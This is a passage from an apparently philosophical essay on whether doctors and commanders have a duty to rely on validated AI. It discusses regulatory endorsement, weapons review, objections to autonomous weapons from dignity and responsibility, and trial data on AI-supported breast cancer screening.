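Users also depend on institutions to tell them when two of the exceptions apply, namely when the question is outside the validated domain and when the program is biased or keeps making the same error. A radiologist can find out for herself that a patient has had surgery, but she can't easily find out that the program misses a rare type of tumour, because she may see one only every few years. Somebody has to collect the errors from many hospitals and tell her. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference, since they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users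 to notice when an exception applies. He says narrow medical imaging programs come close if they have had rigorous clinical validation.

### Why it matters who did the testing

The company that makes a diagnostic program wants to sell it, and an army that has spent years developing a weapon wants to use it. Either could mislead people without lying. Suppose a program is no better than doctors, and each trial has a 1 in 20 chance of making it look better by luck. A company that runs ten trials then has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one favourable result. If it publishes only a favourable one, every number in the publication may be true. A regulator that makes companies register their trials in advance would know about the other nine.

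The radiologist can't find this out by reading the publication more carefully, and neither can the commander who receives a summary of secret tests. If they rely on the maker's word, they risk other people's lives if the maker is dishonest, and those people usually have no say. An independent institution can demand the unfavourable results, inspect the data, require reports of failures and withdraw its endorsement.

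Courts can give the people who hold the evidence a reason to keep it. Berz cites *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which an employer had failed to carry out the noise assessments the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital the same way if it uses a program without recording its recommendations.

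All this shows that validation is valuable evidence of accuracy, but not that a duty depends on it. Suppose a hospital has run its own careful trial for five years and knows that the program finds more cancers at no extra cost, but NICE has not yet looked at it. If endorsement matters because it is evidence, the hospital already has the evidence and ought to adopt the program. If endorsement is a condition in its own right, the hospital has no duty to adopt the program yet, even though it will miss cancers that the program would have found.

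The second answer is hard to accept morally. It is more plausible in law, because doctors need to know in advance what courts will require of them, and they can learn this from a public recommendation. Berz is writing about law, and even she allows that professional custom may eventually replace formal endorsement. The moral version of the view therefore seems better understood as a claim about evidence, because hardly anyone is in this hospital's position and the rest of us have to rely on institutions.

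### Legal review and combat testing of weapons

For weapons, the nearest equivalent of medical regulation is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a reviewer can reject a weapon or attach conditions, such as allowing its use only for defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control.

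More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out the reviews it requires. The treaty doesn't require a standing committee, so a single official can do the job. Most reviews are secret, which makes outsiders doubt how rigorous they are. The United States doesn't accept that Article 36 binds it, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

AI makes the reviewer's work harder. The developers may be unable to explain why a system behaves as it does. The system may have learned from incomplete or biased data, and it may go on learning after the review. An enemy can also tamper with it, or disguise a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport. Buchan says that if a weapon has a very good record of telling fighters from civilians but nobody can explain how it does so, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". This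 slightly overstates the problem, because luck alone is unlikely to produce a long record of success, but without an explanation nobody knows whether the weapon will do as well in the next town.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, by Wood, explains why no single score can establish that a weapon is reliable. A trained marine who keeps sand out of his rifle may get better results in a desert than a beginner gets with the same rifle in a laboratory. Reliability therefore depends on the task, the place and the user, and a sandstorm can change it within an hour. Like the Harpy, the radar-seeking missiles that Wood discusses can hit a civilian target while working exactly as designed. A useful endorsement would therefore have to specify what the weapon is for, where it works and who is trained to use it.

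American policy goes some way towards this. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. If the algorithm, mission, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs new approval. Some systems, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, are exempt from this senior review.

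The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. Paul Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), called this softer than the earlier wording, "ensure". It may also be more realistic, because no test can ensure how a weapon will behave in combat, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the core rules for buying military software are not very specific about this for AI, such as how well a system must perform when conditions change, though supplementary guidance fills the gap.

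Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that armies in recent wars have used AI to help people choose targets before anyone had tested the systems reliably and independently, so the systems are in effect being tested in combat. The report, which does not cover fully autonomous weapons, adds that data from one conflict may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another. On its reading of the law, attackers must be able to anticipate the effects of their weapons, so using a system that nobody understands well enough to do this is unlawful even if no civilian is hurt.

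This fits the middle position well. A commander who launches an untested weapon takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives, and a good result doesn't change that. But Human Rights Watch also says tests can give only a partial picture of such systems. If so, nobody can reasonably demand complete validation. The tests need to cover the conditions in which the commander means to use the weapon and be good enough to compare it with the alternatives.

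### Who has to prove what

Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, divides the burden of proof between defenders and opponents of autonomous weapons. Defenders must show that each model complies with the law of war in tests that realistically reproduce the conditions of its intended use. Zając suspects that many designs will fail, and perhaps all of them for a time. Those who want to ban the whole class on other grounds, such as the risk of more frequent wars, must show that these grounds are strong enough to justify a ban.

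This division exists because the law of war already takes military needs into account, so a general who breaks it because victory requires it is counting those needs twice. Other objections have not yet been balanced against the needs of defence, and governments have a duty to protect their citizens. Zając thinks a government violates this duty if it rejects a revolutionary weapon without a substantial reason, and mentions Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea as places where only military strength protects people from an invader.

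Zając also argues that nobody can show by reasoning alone that every autonomous weapon would break the law. Unmanned fighters, for example, might attack only enemy aircraft inside a zone closed to civilian traffic. Everyone they could target there is a combatant, and aircrew have no way to surrender except by bailing out. The example is a good reply to the claim that no autonomous weapon could be lawful, but we can learn little from it about towns, where the hard cases arise.

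As in Berz's scheme, validation shifts the burden of justification from people who want to use the machine to people who refuse it. But a hospital's duty is to the patients whom the program would diagnose, while the duty Zając describes is to a state's own citizens and depends on how much the weapon helps to defend them. A government could fulfil that duty with a lawful weapon that is no safer for enemy civilians than the one it replaces. A duty to use the weapon that kills fewer civilians has to come from the duty of precautions in attack.

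### Slow institutions and captured ones

Berz's view concerns only when hospitals must use a program. Once a regulator has approved one, a hospital may use it with its patients' informed consent, even if NICE has issued no guidance. This weakens the obvious objection that people die while an institution's endorsement is pending, because those deaths would occur mainly in hospitals that would adopt the program only if they had to.

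Under the middle position, Meehl's duty to find out which method is better falls to the institutions, which are best placed to carry it out. If NICE could assess a program in six months but takes five years, then NICE, or whoever underfunds it, is responsible for much of the delay, and a radiologist who waits for the assessment has a much better excuse than they do.

It is harder to answer the complaint that an institution may serve the people it is supposed to check. In the United States, the department that wants the weapon also tests and approves it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it can waive one or both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Zając expects arms companies and armies to press for lower standards when designs fail their tests, and thinks keeping them high may be the most important task for ethicists who work on these weapons. The pressure is real. CIGI's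 *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the US defence secretary issued a memo in January 2026 on accelerating the military's use of AI.

International standards might help. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that states agree on common methods for validating autonomous weapons. Each government's own staff would do the testing, so no one would have to reveal secrets. Common methods would make it harder to approve a weapon on the basis of an easy test, but outsiders would still have to trust the government's report of the result.

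States have not agreed on binding rules for these weapons either. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a UN arms conference in November 2026 ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Defenders of the middle position can reply that a captured institution is not one that people ought to trust. They have to say this, because otherwise a corrupt regulator could create a duty to use a bad machine just by endorsing it. But then there may be no institution fit to validate autonomous weapons, and so no duty to use them, while commanders go on ordering strikes with existing weapons that may be worse.

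Under the law of war, the commander must still take feasible precautions in tonight's attack, whether or not anyone has set up a trustworthy inspectorate. If the autonomous weapon is lawful and he has good records of its use in similar towns, those records are a reason to choose it. If he has only a summary from the office that bought it, he has much less reason to choose it, because the weapon hasn't been independently tested.

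### Whether people would pass the same tests

Critics can also object that hardly any human decider meets these conditions. A radiologist has passed her exams, but her patients seldom learn how many cancers she misses. Wood points out that human combatants and combat dogs are opaque but can still be highly reliable. If opacity and missing error rates rule out a duty to follow the machine, it is unclear why we should be content to follow the person.

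There are some reasons to check machines more strictly than people. Lange observes that people often show signs when a task is beyond their ability. People also make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch what one radiologist misses, whereas a flaw in a program can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day. An enemy who learns to fool one autonomous weapon can fool every other one of that model.

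These are reasons to test the machine thoroughly before relying on it, but the people should be tested too. A hospital is not being cautious if it rejects a program because the evidence for it is imperfect but keeps a radiologist whose error rate nobody has ever measured.

The demand that the doctor be able to interpret the output is more doubtful. Berz's own comparison with drugs counts against it, since a doctor may properly prescribe a well-tested drug without knowing why it works in a particular patient. Lange cites Durán and Jongsma (2021), who think trust in AI depends on its reliability and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Berz also concedes that explanations sometimes overwhelm doctors instead of helping them.

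The best defence of the condition is that explanations help doctors notice when a program has gone wrong, for example when it highlights the wrong part of a scan. Researchers can test this by comparing the overrides of doctors who see the explanations with those of doctors who don't. If the explanations make no difference, the condition excuses doctors from following some outputs that are more likely to be right than the doctors are.

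Berz could still reply that a doctor must be able to justify a decision "in reasons intelligible to others". But that is a claim about what doctors owe their patients, and someone who accepts it may also have to accept some additional wrong diagnoses.

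## The view that some decisions must stay human even at a cost in lives

Berz's demand for intelligible reasons may leave some patients without a correct diagnosis. Some philosophers accept a much greater loss in decisions to kill, which they think a person must make even if a machine would kill fewer people wrongly.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins call an objection to autonomous weapons deontological if it would still apply to weapons that achieved a just aim with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and a state's own troops. The objection that machines can't tell a rifle from a folded umbrella is not deontological in this sense, because better engineering could fix the problem.

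### Delegating the decision to kill

Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, distinguishes whether a machine could apply the law of war as well as soldiers do from whether it should decide at all. Only evidence can settle the first question. He answers no to the second, however well the machine performs, because he holds that nobody can legitimately delegate the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. In his view, a person must make a considered and informed decision each time.

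He compares this with a court. Due process gives a defendant the right to "question the rules and the appropriateness of their application", as Asaro puts it in a passage quoted by Skerker and colleagues. A program that reached more correct verdicts than judges do would still deprive the defendant of this right, since there would be nobody to put the question to. Military command is similar. A general can hand authority to a colonel because the colonel, unlike a machine, can answer for how he uses it, and the general must then supervise him.

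Asaro thinks that if software distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, it should advise them. He also thinks human involvement is not enough by itself, because a badly trained operator who approves a stream of targets without time to think may be no better than an automaton.

This compromise may sacrifice some of the machine's accuracy. As with the radiologist and the program, Asaro's rule may cost no lives if the operator overrides the software only when he knows something relevant that it doesn't, but it may cost some if he overrides it whenever he disagrees. If he always takes its advice, his decision is the kind of formality that Asaro condemns. (Asaro would let states discuss exempting missile defences, which leave no time for a decision, from a ban.)

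The comparison with courts is also weaker than it looks, because an army may lawfully bomb enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks without giving them a hearing. The comparison works better for targeted killings, where officials may spend weeks deciding whether a particular man is a terrorist, on evidence he might be able to rebut.

It also isn't obvious that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has delegated the decision. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that a person decides to attack enemy soldiers when programming the weapon, and the weapon only selects which of them to attack. When a crew fires a mortar at enemy positions, chance also determines which soldiers die, but we don't think the crew has delegated its authority to the shell. Asaro could answer that a shell doesn't judge who counts as a soldier. The commander has delegated something important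 if the autonomous weapon has to make that judgement, but much less if it can attack only tanks.

### Respect for the person attacked

Robert Sparrow concedes more to defenders of autonomous weapons than most critics do. In a 2016 article he agrees that the weapons are unlikely to work well in towns for the foreseeable future. But he thinks they might identify submarines, aircraft or tanks in a defined area more reliably than people can, because few civilians are present and military vehicles have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. The main remaining difficulty is recognising enemies who can no longer fight. A warship holed below the waterline, with every sailor working to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one about to fire.

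Sparrow doesn't think it is enough for autonomous weapons to be better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters can't justify it by saying others kill three. But Sparrow's main argument would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian.

Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel holds that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a subject, and must express an attitude to him rather than just to the situation. A soldier who shoots an enemy because the enemy is attacking him can meet this condition. An army that bombs the enemy's family to make him surrender does not, because it treats the family as a means of pressuring him. Sparrow infers that killing in war requires a relationship between persons. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to have decided whether this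 person should live or die.

Sparrow raises an objection to his own argument, that the machine may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and whoever it kills. The officer doesn't know who that will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, or someone who lays a landmine. Sparrow therefore also argues that even if there is a relationship, it is disrespectful.

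What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found widespread hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and he thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful. He concludes that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons as evil in themselves, though he admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

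In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves reply that the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory and so cannot make a moral difference. Skerker and colleagues summarise two other arguments from the exchange. An autonomous weapon that was much better than soldiers at sparing civilians might show more respect by Nagel's own standard, because it would attack only the enemy's military capacity. And the weapons that people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a bullet causes no more suffering when a machine fires it than when a soldier does.

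Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout tills at first but got used to them, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery is a disrespectful way to kill. Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons might be different, since most people would rarely see one.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with corpses is that leaving a corpse alone doesn't usually lead to anyone's death. If soldiers could save ten civilians only by mutilating a corpse, most of us would want them to do it. A convention can make an act disrespectful, and normally wrong, without making it wrong whatever the consequences. Civilians may die if an army refuses to use autonomous weapons, and the army owes them respect too.

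### Acting for the right reasons

In a 2015 paper, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that people who decide matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Just war theory traditionally requires this of those who start a war, and the paper extends the requirement to the soldiers who fight. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes their main example. A sociopath joins the army of a country defending itself against an invasion. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he doesn't regard their suffering as bad either. He likes following orders, so he obeys the rules that protect civilians, and he kills scores of enemy soldiers. Purves and his co-authors think that anyone who objects to sending this man to war should also object to sending an autonomous weapon. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness,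 and the machine has none of these.

Two of the three later acknowledged, in their paper with Skerker, that a machine that can't act for the right reasons also can't act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge, a concern with motives is a reason to replace them with machines. Dombrovszki adds that it may be enough for the commander who gives the order to have the right intention.

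The example also doesn't settle what to do if the sociopath is better at sparing civilians than his replacement would be. Suppose he is so calm under fire that he shoots two fewer bystanders a year. His officers may find him disturbing, but they would struggle to explain to the families of the two additional victims why they had replaced him.

### What soldiers permit each other to do

Skerker and colleagues look for an objection that doesn't depend on soldiers' motives. They start from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that opposing soldiers may attack each other, whichever side has the just cause. Ordinarily, people have a right not to be killed by others. On their account, a soldier cedes part of this right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gains permission to attack them.

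No soldier expressly gives up the full right not to be attacked. The account models what soldiers' duties imply. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, which is why a tourist must obey the local police. Soldiers on both sides serve such institutions, and neither side could do its job if the other kept its full right not to be attacked.

They argue that only someone capable of having duties can hold a permission of this kind. Having duties requires appreciating the value of human life, which people come to do through knowing that they will die and caring about their own projects. A machine can follow a rule against shooting civilians, but it can't tell a moral rule from a rule for matching shirts and ties. Soldiers therefore can't cede to it their right not to be attacked. A commander can't pass on his own permission either, just as an accountant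 who may see your financial documents may not send them to another firm. They conclude that every target of such a weapon is illegitimate, even an enemy soldier advancing with a rifle.

This avoids the problem about motives, because it requires only that the killer be able to act for moral reasons. A soldier who kills out of hatred still has that ability.

The account is less convincing against the reply that the machine is just a tool. Skerker and colleagues accept this reply for unsophisticated weapons, because there the commander does the killing. They object to weapons that follow the moral rules of war at least as well as soldiers do. They think a machine could do this without moral understanding, because soldiers break the rules not only through bad moral judgement but also by mistaking a camera for a gun or reacting a moment too late, and a machine might make far fewer such mistakes.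 Their view has the strange result that, in a place with no civilians, a commander may use a crude autonomous weapon but would wrong the enemy by using a more discriminating one.

Skerker and colleagues' accountant example also suggests a reply to their argument. The accountant may send your documents to another firm if you agree. If we can model soldiers as letting human enemies attack them because both sides benefit, perhaps we can also model them as letting enemy commanders use a machine that is less likely to shoot them after they surrender. The permission would belong to the commander, who can have duties, so soldiers would not be ceding a right to a machine, which Skerker and colleagues would say nobody can do.

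They don't claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are always wrong. Their aim is to explain why many people find the idea grotesque, and they take no stand on whether such objections outweigh the lives that the weapons might save. (One of the three says in a footnote that he doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.)

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

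Sparrow's earlier argument, from 2007, is about responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame here:

- The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it did.
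- The commander gave a lawful order and, like an officer whose subordinate disobeys, is not responsible for the crime.
- The machine can't be a fitting object of punishment unless it can suffer, and by then it would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would be no moral gain.

Sparrow thinks it is wrong to wage war by means that will probably lead to killings for which nobody is responsible. He says anyone who does so is treating the enemy like vermin.

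Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's view of the commander. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too capable for others to control fully but not capable enough to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that when child soldiers kill, the adults who armed them and sent them out are clearly responsible. Likewise, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive alone can't escape responsibility by saying that the learner could nearly drive.

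They then explain how responsibility works for machines with less autonomy than Sparrow imagines. Every engineered system has a tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires of it. The right level for a bridge depends on its value, the cost of making it stronger, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. If a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, and making it strong enough to survive would have wasted resources, nobody is at fault for the deaths.

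A single case can't show whether a drug meets its tolerance level. Suppose the tolerance level for the malaria drug mefloquine is that no more than 1 in 1,000 patients suffer hallucinations. When one patient hallucinates, a regulator can't tell whether anything has gone wrong without knowing how many others took the drug and what happened to them. The manufacturer is responsible for selling a product that it knows can cause harm, and may owe the patient compensation, but it isn't to blame if the drug meets the tolerance level.

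An autonomous weapon would be like the drug in this respect. If the tolerance level allowed it to attack one civilian for every 100 fighters, nobody would be to blame for civilian deaths within that rate. People would still be responsible for setting the level, building the weapon to meet it and using the weapon only in suitable conditions. Simpson and Müller conclude that there would be a gap in blame rather than in responsibility, and that we already accept such gaps with bridges and drugs. (Whether civilians can reasonably object to the risk is a further question.)

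States can also take responsibility when no individual can. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base without permission and was later charged with murdering 17 Afghan civilians. The United States compensated those affected, although he had acted outside the chain of command.

Sparrow could reply that compensation is not enough, and that somebody should stand trial for bombing men who had surrendered. Trials can deter crimes and publicly recognise that the victims were wronged, but that is a weak reason to prefer the decider that commits more wrongful killings. Parents would hardly prefer a soldier who kills their child and can be punished for it to a machine that would not kill the child.

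### Whether the same arguments rule out driverless cars

Dombrovszki argues that philosophers judge autonomous weapons by a standard they don't apply to other machines. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, it is also hard to say whether the manufacturer or the owner is responsible, and the car can't be. But writers on driverless cars mostly treat this as a problem to solve, while writers on weapons treat it as a reason for a ban. Cars can't act for moral reasons either, even when they have to choose whom to hit. Hacking and malfunctions could also affect automated diagnosis, Dombrovszki adds, but few people would stop developing it for that reason.

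Purves, Jenkins and Strawser anticipate this parity objection and reply that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons make them all the time. Dombrovszki answers that soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so the fair comparison is how many innocent people each kills by accident. Dombrovszki adds that a weapon's purpose in a just war may be to protect innocent people.

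He is right that rarity is a weak defence. If a decision about someone's life requires a moral agent, it requires one even when it comes up only once a year. Purves and his co-authors are prepared to accept this consequence, and call it plausible that "no autonomous system could meet this bar".

A better distinction is that a weapon selects a person in order to kill him, while a car that kills a pedestrian has failed to do what it was meant to do. Asaro's argument, Sparrow's argument from respect and the argument from the moral equality of combatants are mainly about the deliberate use of force, so someone can accept them and still travel in a driverless car. The arguments about responsibility and the right reasons also apply to accidental deaths, so anyone who relies on them has to object to the car as well or explain why it is an exception.

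This distinction helps less with wrongful deaths. When a weapon kills a civilian nobody meant to kill, the death is an accident, like the pedestrian's. If fewer accidents are a good reason to accept vehicles that can't be blamed, they are also a good reason to accept weapons that can't be blamed, and opponents have to show that the objections to deliberate killing outweigh that reason.

### Medicine, where the patient can consent

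Most of these arguments are much weaker in medicine. Skerker and colleagues have to model soldiers as giving permission, but the woman with a shadow on her scan can give it herself. If she wants the program to settle whether she has a biopsy, her doctor would show her little respect by refusing. The argument about motives is also less worrying. Many patients would probably choose an indifferent surgeon with excellent results over a caring one whose patients die more often. And if the program misses a cancer, the hospital that chose it can be responsible, much as the maker of mefloquine is.

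Consent doesn't always have this effect. Defenders of drones have argued that villagers in Pakistan's tribal areas prefer drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that such consent is in many ways coerced, because armed forces will endanger the villagers whichever they choose. A patient choosing between a radiologist and a program is not coerced in the same way, because the radiologist didn't cause her tumour.

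Consent can also be a reason to let a human decide. If a patient wants a person to read her scan, even though the person misses more cancers, the risk is mainly to her own life, and she is entitled to take it. But her choice doesn't entitle the radiologist to insist on deciding for patients who would prefer the program.

Asaro's argument is stronger where a program decides between patients. If two people need the last bed in an intensive care unit, the one who doesn't get it has probably not agreed to let a program choose. Asaro suggests that arguments like his might apply to automated decisions to deny healthcare, as well as to arrest, deportation and eviction. The patient who is denied the bed has no one who can hear why the rule should not apply to her. A right of appeal to a person could provide this, if there is time, without requiring a person to make every initial decision.

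Pope Leo XIV (2026) sets limits on a wider range of decisions. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address of 30 October to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, he said that certain decisions must never be delegated. He warned that a person on a list of suspects or in a border-control database risks becoming a mere piece of data. He also said that people must oversee every decision that bears on someone's life or liberty, or on whether to use force, and that their oversight must be "effective, informed, and responsible", as translated in Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

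Taken literally, this requirement covers the radiologist as well as the commander, because a diagnosis can affect whether someone lives. But a hospital may well satisfy it without having doctors decide every case, if it monitors the program's errors and lets doctors override the program. The Pope is stricter about weapons and has encouraged states to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous ones.

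Silverman also quotes a joint statement from August by the heads of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross, who described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line. That phrase doesn't cover diagnosis or driverless cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a weapon that attacks only tanks, since tanks have people in them.

### How many deaths a human decision is worth

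Leveringhaus acknowledges more openly than most that keeping people in charge may mean more deaths. He defends human control on the grounds that a soldier can refuse to fire, out of pity or mercy, while an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming. But he accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up this possibility, because enemy soldiers have no right to mercy. He thinks the number of lives saved would have to be high, and that defenders of the weapons have to prove it. As he understands them, objections based on dignity rule out the weapons no matter how many lives they would save.

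Suppose that during a war, strikes by human operators would wrongly kill 105 people, and the same strikes by autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 100. Someone might think the five extra deaths are terrible but still worth accepting to keep the decisions human. Now suppose the operators would wrongly kill 1,000 people and the weapons still only 100. If no level of performance can make it legitimate to delegate these decisions to machines, as Asaro holds, then humans must make them in both cases. Sparrow says the strength of the case for the weapons depends partly on how we weigh the number of deaths against what we owe to people, but he doesn't say how many deaths would be too many.

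Insisting on human decisions no matter how many more people die is harder to defend here than holding to an absolute rule in some familiar moral dilemmas. Someone who won't kill one innocent person to save five can at least say that he has killed nobody. An army that insists on human decisions can't say this, because its own strikes kill the additional 900 people.

Asaro's best answer would be that the army should use neither method and call off its strikes. But an army defending a city may be unable to do this without leaving the city's people to be killed. If it has to strike, it must choose between the methods.

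Setting a limit on the additional deaths is also difficult. Anyone who accepts five but not 900 has to say roughly where the limit lies and what makes a human decision worth that many lives. The answer may depend on whether a human decision matters because it respects the enemy, allows a chance of mercy or leaves someone to put on trial. Those who think there is no limit have to explain why an army may wrongly kill any number of additional people to keep the decision human.

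## How accurate doctors, machines and the two together are

The number of lives lost by leaving a decision to humans depends on how much better the machine is. Medicine has large trials on this, but they measure different things. A few track patients' health over time, others count the diseases doctors find, and many only score answers to written cases.

### Cancer screening

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in the group with AI support, a program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. The program also marked suspicious spots for them.

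Screening with the program found more cancers, but that doesn't prove it made anyone healthier, because some of those cancers might never have caused illness. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. Lund University presents this as 12 per cent fewer, but there were only 82 cases against 93, and the results are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial showed that the program makes screening at most slightly worse by this measure, and quite possibly better.

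Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with the program and 73.8 per cent without it. It cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Studies of routine screening had similar results but are easier to doubt. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used a program with about 202,000 whose radiologists didn't. With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But they chose when to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with a program, and false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63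 per cent.

The average across studies is less impressive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found that reading with AI detected cancers at almost exactly the same rate as ordinary double reading. A hospital that adopts AI can therefore be more confident of saving radiologists' time than of finding more cancers. Saving time could still spare patients harm, since Britain has about 30 per cent fewer radiologists than it needs.

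In colonoscopy, programs help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors using a program found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent for doctors working without one. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later got cancer.

### What people add to the program in breast screening

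In MASAI at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial can't show how the program would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's program on old scans from 115,973 British women whose health over the next 39 months was known. Several of the researchers work for Google. The program flagged 54.1 per cent of the cancers that doctors found in that period, while the first person to read each scan had flagged 43.7 per cent. It also wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of healthy women, compared with 4.8 per cent for the human readers.

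Per 1,000 women, that is about 2 more cancers and 9 more false alarms. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 25 times as bad as a false alarm should clearly prefer the program. But some of the additional cancers were diagnosed only years later, and the program precisely located only 58 per cent of the interval cancers it flagged, so a doctor who recalled these women might have found nothing.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a combination closer to British practice. In Britain, two people normally read each scan, and others arbitrate (make the final decision) in some cases, such as when the two disagree. The researchers replaced the second reader with Google's program and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs, using old scans from 45,602 women. The combination caught 49.2 per cent of cancers, compared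 with 48.0 per cent for two human readers. It also cleared slightly more healthy women and took about 40 per cent less reading time.

Before arbitration, the human reader, the program or both had flagged 65.4 per cent of the cancers, but both had cleared only 88.2 per cent of healthy women. Arbitration raised the second figure to 96.8 per cent by removing about 3,900 false alarms, but it also dismissed about 117 women with a cancer that doctors found then or later. It avoided about 33 false alarms for each cancer dismissed, so it did more good than harm only if a missed cancer is less than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

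That calculation may be unfair to the arbitrators. Experts located 84 cancers that the program had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed. In 36 of them, the program had marked the wrong place, so recalling those women might not have led to an earlier diagnosis.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two radiologists / program with one or two radiologists | 5.0 / 6.4 | 20 / 22 |
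| Germany | Two radiologists / two radiologists with program | 5.7 / 6.7 | 38 / 37 |
| Britain, with arbitration | Two readers / one reader and program | 7.6 / 7.8 | 42 / 39 |
| Britain, without arbitration | First reader / program alone | 7.5 / 9.3 | 55 / 65 |

The Swedish recall figures come from an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women. The rows are not comparable with one another because the countries screen different women and the studies counted cancers over different periods.

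England began a larger trial on 23 November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that the NHS will change its practice only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as the current method. The trial should therefore show whether a program can replace the second radiologist, but not whether it can replace both.

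### Diagnosis by language models

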